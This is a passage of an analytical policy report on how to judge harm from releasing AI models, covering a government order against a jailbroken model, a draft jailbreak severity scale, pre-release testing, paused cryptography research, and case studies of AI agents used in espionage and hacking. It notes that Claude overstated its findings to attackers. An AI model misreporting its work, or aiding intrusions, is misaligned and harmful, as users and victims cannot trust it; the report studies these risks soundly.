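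The order also matched the danger poorly. It distinguished people by nationality, though an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one. It covered Mythos 5, whose approved users didn't need to bypass Fable's safeguards, so defenders lost some of their head start because of a bypass that didn't change what they could do. Because the government published no estimate of the harm it expected, outsiders can't tell whether officials considered these drawbacks.

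mtslive also argues that judging a model by its ability alone misses how the danger changes. Releasing Mythos without safeguards in July would have been less dangerous than releasing it in February, because defenders had used the months in between to repair software. A government that looked only at test scores would treat the two dates alike.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown. Unlike software vulnerabilities, jailbreaks have no standard severity score. After the dispute, Anthropic began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft of 30 June has four criteria, the first of which covers whether the same ability is available elsewhere. The last column applies the criteria to the Amazon report as an illustration, since Anthropic did not publish scores for the case.

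| Criterion | High score | Fable 5 in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Helps even experts far more than existing tools, including other AI models | Very low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, since the known results were a few vulnerabilities and one demonstration |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works almost at once, with little human skill | Uncertain, because a demonstration is only part of an attack |
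| Discoverability | Widely known and available online | Moderate, since specialists had found it within three days of the launch |

The first two criteria concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon that gain could lead to real damage. This resembles a calculation of expected harm, but Anthropic has not explained how to combine the scores, and the choice of method could change the result. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3, the Amazon jailbreak gets 0, 1, 2 and 2, and another jailbreak gets 2, 1, 1 and 1. Both add up to 5, but only the second gives attackers anything they lacked. Multiplying the scores gives 0 for the first and 2 for the second, which is a better guide to added harm.

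The scale also uses a different baseline from California's. It compares a jailbreak with everything widely available, including other AI models, so the eight models that reproduced the demonstration count in Anthropic's favour. SB 53 doesn't let a developer discount information because other AI models can provide it. A moving baseline suits the question in June of whether switching off one model would prevent any harm. But as weaker models improve, a jailbreak that would have been alarming a year earlier will get a low score, even though the public is in more danger than before.

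For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that someone is already using to disrupt power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start work on a remedy as soon as it confirms the severity. It has not set a score at which it would switch off a model or thinks a government should. The companies that write the scale also sell the models, so a government would have good reason to ask for independent scoring.

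### Government testing before release

A government could avoid such a dispute by examining a model before its public release. On 2 June, a week before Fable's launch, the president signed an executive order on promoting advanced AI innovation and security. The order created a clearinghouse in which federal agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order.

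CAISI and AISI do much of the testing. Both examine what a model can do, and before Fable's launch the American government and AISI also tried to break its safeguards. AISI has no power to stop a release. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department shut off a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly, although it isn't clear whether they had reached that view by 12 June.

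The tests before Fable's launch could not prevent the dispute because nobody had agreed on what would count as passing. A laboratory can measure how hard a safeguard is to break, but the government would need something like a risk threshold to decide whether that is hard enough.

Governments have one advantage over developers in estimating harm, because their intelligence agencies study how many people want to attack and how good those people's current tools are. A developer can measure how often its model completes an attack, but it knows little about either. The agencies could estimate the number of attempts, the factor on which the two published baselines for ransomware differed most. But much of their evidence is secret, so outsiders would have to trust the result.

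The American process has become more demanding since June, though much of it is hidden. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to preview its GPT-5.6 models for the government before their wider release in July. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares this to a "secret regulatory regime".

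Secrecy can be justified when explaining a decision would teach attackers something, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing decisions and developers from learning the standard from a rival's rejection. DeepLearning.AI doubts that governments should intervene in releases, partly because rules might protect a few large companies. If governments do intervene, it wants the process to be stable and predictable. Its founder sits on Amazon's board, as the article discloses, but Anthropic, on the other side of the June dispute, asked for much the same thing.

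### The cryptography findings

In late 2026 the government went further and, according to several news reports, tried to slow research on unreleased models. The research concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret.

Anthropic had published such research before. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers used Mythos Preview to find a better attack on a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals little they could use.

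While separately testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI later found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and reported them to the government. VandeHei writes that the companies believed they plausibly could break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

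A day later, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, citing fear that China might steal the work as one reason, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

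In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause. Both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

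Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports caution in disclosing discoveries, since defenders may need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that people trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement cites her argument, and the companies have an interest in it too.

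Her argument is strong when nobody has found the weakness yet. Suppose a foreign agency will discover it in 2029 and replacing the vulnerable systems takes three years. If American researchers find it in 2026 and warn others, the replacement can finish just in time. If they stop looking, replacement may not start until someone notices the attacks, and the systems will be exposed for three years or more.

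The argument is weaker once the warning is out. Defenders already know they should move to the new standards, so they would learn less from a working attack than they did from the discovery of the weakness. A thief would gain much more from the working attack. Further research could still show which systems to replace first, and other ciphers may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. A pause only on finishing attacks against systems that people are already replacing would therefore be easier to defend than a pause on all cryptography research. The public accounts don't make clear which pause the NSA wanted.

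The damage thresholds in California and New York would hardly help decide the matter. If a person robs a bank using a method for breaking encryption that a model provided, the model has not carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, so the loss could exceed $1 billion and still fall outside both definitions.

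## What harm followed earlier releases

The laws in California and New York set the threshold for catastrophic damage at $1 billion. None of the best-documented attacks using AI has a measured loss near that amount, although people have warned about the misuse of language models since 2019. The warnings may have been exaggerated, the precautions may have worked, or much of the damage may have gone uncounted.

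### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs in a matching style. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It published only a small version, with 124 million weights, and called the limited release an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

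OpenAI used the nine months to study GPT-2 with outside researchers. In a survey by a team at Cornell, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the largest version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" so far. By then the delay offered little protection, because two recent Brown University graduates had published their own model of the same size in August.

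Lessons from GPT-2's release are hard to apply to current models. People who think AI companies exaggerate their models' dangers cite it because the feared surge in fake text did not follow. But GPT-2's writing often drifted off topic, and a propagandist could already hire a better writer, so the release probably added little harm however OpenAI timed it. Supporters of staged release cite it because OpenAI gathered evidence at each stage before deciding on the next. Releasing progressively larger versions still gave OpenAI only limited control, since it could stop at any point but could not take back the versions it had already published.

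The fear was more premature than wrong. Seven years later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported a ransomware analyst's warning that criminals could run GLM-5.2 on their own machines to write phishing emails and fraud scripts.

### Attacks with AI in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), and the agent did 80–90% of the intrusion work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, confirms only a handful of successful break-ins and gives no figure for financial losses. Claude also overstated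 its findings, according to the report, so the attackers had to check its work.

Claude's share of the work does not measure the harm it added, which depends on whether the group used the saved time to run more operations. A state agency could have done the same spying with more staff. But if people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations, provided nothing else limits it. Anthropic could not see what the group did outside Claude.

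The security company Trend Micro describes a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The group used an AI agent from the first break-in onwards, and in some cases stole the data it wanted.

Hackers attacked Taiwan's government in July 2026, and the attack became public in August. Over four days, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records, according to ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a repost of a CNN report. Those figures come from Dream, an Israeli company that discovered the attack and sells security products. Up to eight agents worked at once under a system that chose their next steps.

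Accounts of the attack differ on how independent the agents were. The head of Taiwan's internet registry believed it was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry instead described a hybrid of manual work and AI agents. In the same article, the security researcher Cris Thomas points out that "There's still a human in there somewhere", since somebody had to choose the target and set the goal. Both descriptions may be true if people planned the campaign and the agents ran most of it. The difference matters for estimating harm because a campaign that needs a skilled operator can grow only as fast as the supply of operators.

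Reports also differ on how far the attack reached. AsiaOne writes that the agents scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. Lagonsin (2026) writes in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that the campaign "moved into" connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. A break-in at an energy company could cost far more than a scan, which may cost the victim nothing. The ministry said the affected bodies had finished dealing with the incident but gave no figure for the damage.

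Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. In about 67% of them, or roughly 560, their users had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malicious software, according to The Star's *AI Is changing how cyber attacks happen* (2026). The count covers only people whom Anthropic caught, and some of the attacks may have failed or never happened.

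*One in Four Malicious Breaches Are Now AI-Enabled* (Valverde, 2026) cites a finding by IBM, which sells security services, that AI-enabled breaches cost victims an average of $6 million each, about $1 million more than the average breach worldwide. For 100 such breaches, the harm that AI added could be $600 million if none would have happened without it, or about $100 million if all would have happened anyway and AI only made the damage worse. It could be zero if they would have happened anyway and cost more only because criminals who use AI tend to choose richer victims.

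### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Researchers noticed several bugs in it in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers did not fix them. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the security firm Calif used AI to help develop working exploits in 2026. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell. Calif told the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, and a months-long effort began to get patches to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October.

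Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI credited frontier AI with finding the flaws before attackers did. But some attackers knew of the flaws before the patches came out. They may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Whittaker still judges that the secrecy largely held.

The evidence changed almost daily:

| Date in October | What people knew |
|---|---|
| 17 | Attackers make the first known attempts |
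| 21 | Patches become public, and the US cyber agency CISA has seen no exploitation |
| 22 | Attackers have made millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials have seen none succeed |
| 23 | Unit 42, a security research team, links a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws |
| 24 | A researcher reports successful attacks on decoy servers |
| 25 | Unit 42 withdraws its claim |
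| 26 | CISA confirms that attackers are exploiting the flaws |
| 29 | Security firms report a small number of successful attacks on real or monitored systems |

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) gives the first date. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) covers the 22nd, and *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) covers the following days. Alspach also notes that CISA did not know whether any ransomware gang had used the flaws.

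The reports of 29 October are the most serious. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, writes that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Dream reported that a group it believed was Chinese had compromised 24 firewalls in a separate campaign. Two of these appeared to belong to an environment affiliated with the US government, where the attackers also obtained account credentials. Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but this does not show how much the tools helped. CISA declined to comment on Dream's report.

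Websites did not fail en masse within a week, as many people had feared they would. The early patches were part of the reason, because they protected the hosts with the most servers before most attackers knew where to look. Unpatched servers provide a rough comparison, since Whittaker wrote on 30 October that millions of websites and servers still had no patch. If the patches had been the main protection, millions of attempts should have led to many known break-ins on those machines. They led to very few, which suggests that the difficulty of exploiting the flaws mattered more at first.

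That difficulty was mostly luck. A vice-president of Germany's cyber agency told reporters that officials had expected attackers to move much faster. In late October, the security commentator Sanabria believed that none of the publicly available exploits worked, and was glad that the two firms with working ones had kept them private. That precaution may not last, since a researcher at another firm told CNBC his team had built an exploit in less than a day.

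Warning and luck also reinforced each other, because every day that attackers struggled gave owners another day to patch. There is less evidence of lasting resilience. A consultant quoted by Alspach expected small and medium-sized businesses to suffer most because they lack the staff to respond quickly. Whittaker adds that the PHP Foundation receives more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. The alarm also led Japanese banks and airlines to take services offline as a precaution, and nobody has published what that cost. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

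Programs contain many old bugs that experts have dismissed as harmless, and a better model can turn some of them into exploits. An estimate of the harm from releasing a model would leave out these bugs if it counted only the flaws that attackers could already use.

### Looking for harm from GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. No known published investigation has traced a loss to GLM-5.3 since the weights came out. The attacks on Mexico and Taiwan came too early to involve its weights, and Dream named other models in the firewall attacks.

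There is some reason to think the harm really has been small. In June, a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that criminals were not yet skilled enough to use AI as they wanted, and that many of the AI-written exploits then in circulation were poor.

However, investigators learned of AI's part in the known attacks only because they had unusually good evidence:

| Attack | How investigators knew about the AI | What they counted |
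|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The provider could see use of its own model | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins |
| Mexico, 2025–26 | Leaked conversations | Six government bodies |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Dream recovered the agents' entire workspace | 85 accounts, 2,500 records |
| Firewalls, October 2026 | Dream recovered the attackers' tools and logs | 24 firewalls |

A careful criminal with a downloaded model would leave none of this behind. Suppose that 20% of victims disclose a break-in, that investigators recover the attacker's files in 10% of those cases, and that half of those recoveries reveal which model was used. Investigators would then trace only 1% of break-ins to a particular model. Even if criminals had used GLM-5.3 in 100 successful attacks, there would be a 37% chance that nobody had traced any of them to it. These percentages are invented, but they would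 have to be much higher for the lack of known attacks using GLM-5.3 to be reassuring.

Victims often have good reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of lawsuits and embarrassment. Dream declined to name the government it had found under attack, and Taiwan confirmed the July attack only after Dream had published its report. Victims who do speak may not know which model was involved. In July, Hugging Face did not know at first.

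Harm can also come long after a release. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attackers only left themselves a way back in. If they use it next year, an analyst who checks for damage three months after the release will miss the harm.

Successful prevention makes the record even harder to interpret, because the better the precautions, the less a quiet outcome shows about whether the danger was real. Suppose that before the PHP patches an analyst saw a 50% chance that the flaws were dangerous enough for mass break-ins, and that good preparation prevents such break-ins 90% of the time when the danger is real. After a quiet month, the analyst should still think there is a 47% chance that the danger was real. If there had been no preparation, and mass break-ins were certain if the danger was real, the same quiet month would have shown that the flaws were not that dangerous.

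### What a quiet year shows

Suppose pessimists expect a major AI-enabled disaster once every 10 years on average, or 0.10 a year, and optimists expect one every 50 years, or 0.02 a year. If disasters occur independently at a steady rate *r*, the chance of a year without one is e^(−*r*), which is 90.5% for the pessimists and 98.0% for the optimists. Both groups therefore think any given year will very probably pass without a disaster.

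To update the odds between the two views, an observer multiplies them by the ratio of those chances:

90.5% / 98.0% = 0.92.

A quiet year therefore lowers the odds in favour of the pessimists by only about 8%. An observer who began by thinking the two views equally likely would have these beliefs later:

| What happens | Chance that the pessimists are right |
|---|---|
| One quiet year | 48% |
| 5 quiet years | 40% |
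| 10 quiet years | 31% |
| 20 quiet years | 17% |
| One disaster in the first year | 82% |

A single disaster raises the estimated risk of misuse about as much as 20 years without one lowers it. The only way to learn about the risk quickly is therefore through a disaster, which everyone wants to prevent.

A year without a major attack is stronger evidence against people who predict a very high rate of attacks. In the GovAI survey, the median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026 if AI let many more hackers write elite exploits, while the median superforecaster gave 15%. A year without such a worm would lower the odds that the experts' estimate is right, rather than the superforecasters', by about 31%. This holds only if a model that gave hackers this ability was widely available all year, and nobody has shown that one was.

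The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but the rate changes when models improve within months. In the seven years since GPT-2, models that can build complete exploits by themselves have been available for anyone to download for only a few months. Those months are the relevant record for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the earlier years are mostly evidence about weaker models.

### Predictions and incident reports

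*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, looks at how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a terrorist attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. A pre-mortem imagines that something has already gone wrong and works back to the likely causes. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur. Researchers can learn more from an event if they write down such predictions beforehand.

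A prediction is *falsifiable* if some possible finding would prove it wrong. For example, one analyst might give an 80% chance that the first such attacker will use an open-weight model, and another might give 30%. If the attacker does, the odds favouring the first analyst over the second rise by a factor of about 2.7, even though the two could agree about how often attacks happen. Writing the predictions down also makes it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that the attack confirmed what they already believed.

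Predictions of this kind can be tested only after an attack, and only if investigators find out what happened. If the attacker ran the model on a private computer and then destroyed the computer, nobody could check the prediction against that attack.

Ordinary attacks are much more common than disasters, so good records of them would provide evidence sooner. Suppose one forecast is 100 successful ransomware attacks on clinics in a year, and another is 120 because a new model has become public. If the true count is 100 and the attacks are independent, the odds against the higher forecast rise almost sixfold. It would take about 22 years without a disaster to shift the odds between the pessimists and the optimists that far. The count would be less informative if attacks came in waves, and counting small attacks can't establish how bad a rare worm would be. But it would help narrow the gap between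 the two published baselines for ransomware.

Present records are too thin to show what harm followed earlier releases. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, according to AsiaOne. In a total like that, a four-day campaign by AI agents counts no more than any other entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026), summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike on how state-backed and other groups use AI. The summary mentions no particular victim or loss, so an analyst cannot tell whether other entries cover the same attacks.

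California and New York require incident reports from developers, who may never hear of an attack that used a downloaded model. Reports from victims would fill part of that gap if they gave the loss, the model if known, and the evidence that it was used. The evidence matters because early accounts can be wrong. Unit 42 retracted its first statement, which attributed a break-in to PHP flaws that may not have caused it, and a database that recorded that statement as fact would have been unreliable. Reports should also cover failed attacks, because estimating the chance of success requires data on both failures and successes.

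Confidentiality would encourage victims to report attacks. American pilots can report mistakes and near misses in confidence to a scheme run by NASA, which publishes the reports without names. A similar scheme for hacking would probably see reports rise sharply in its first years as more victims learned of it, even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Analysts could correct for this by following a fixed group of organisations, such as 1,000 clinics that agree to report every break-in, and comparing their losses before and after a major release.
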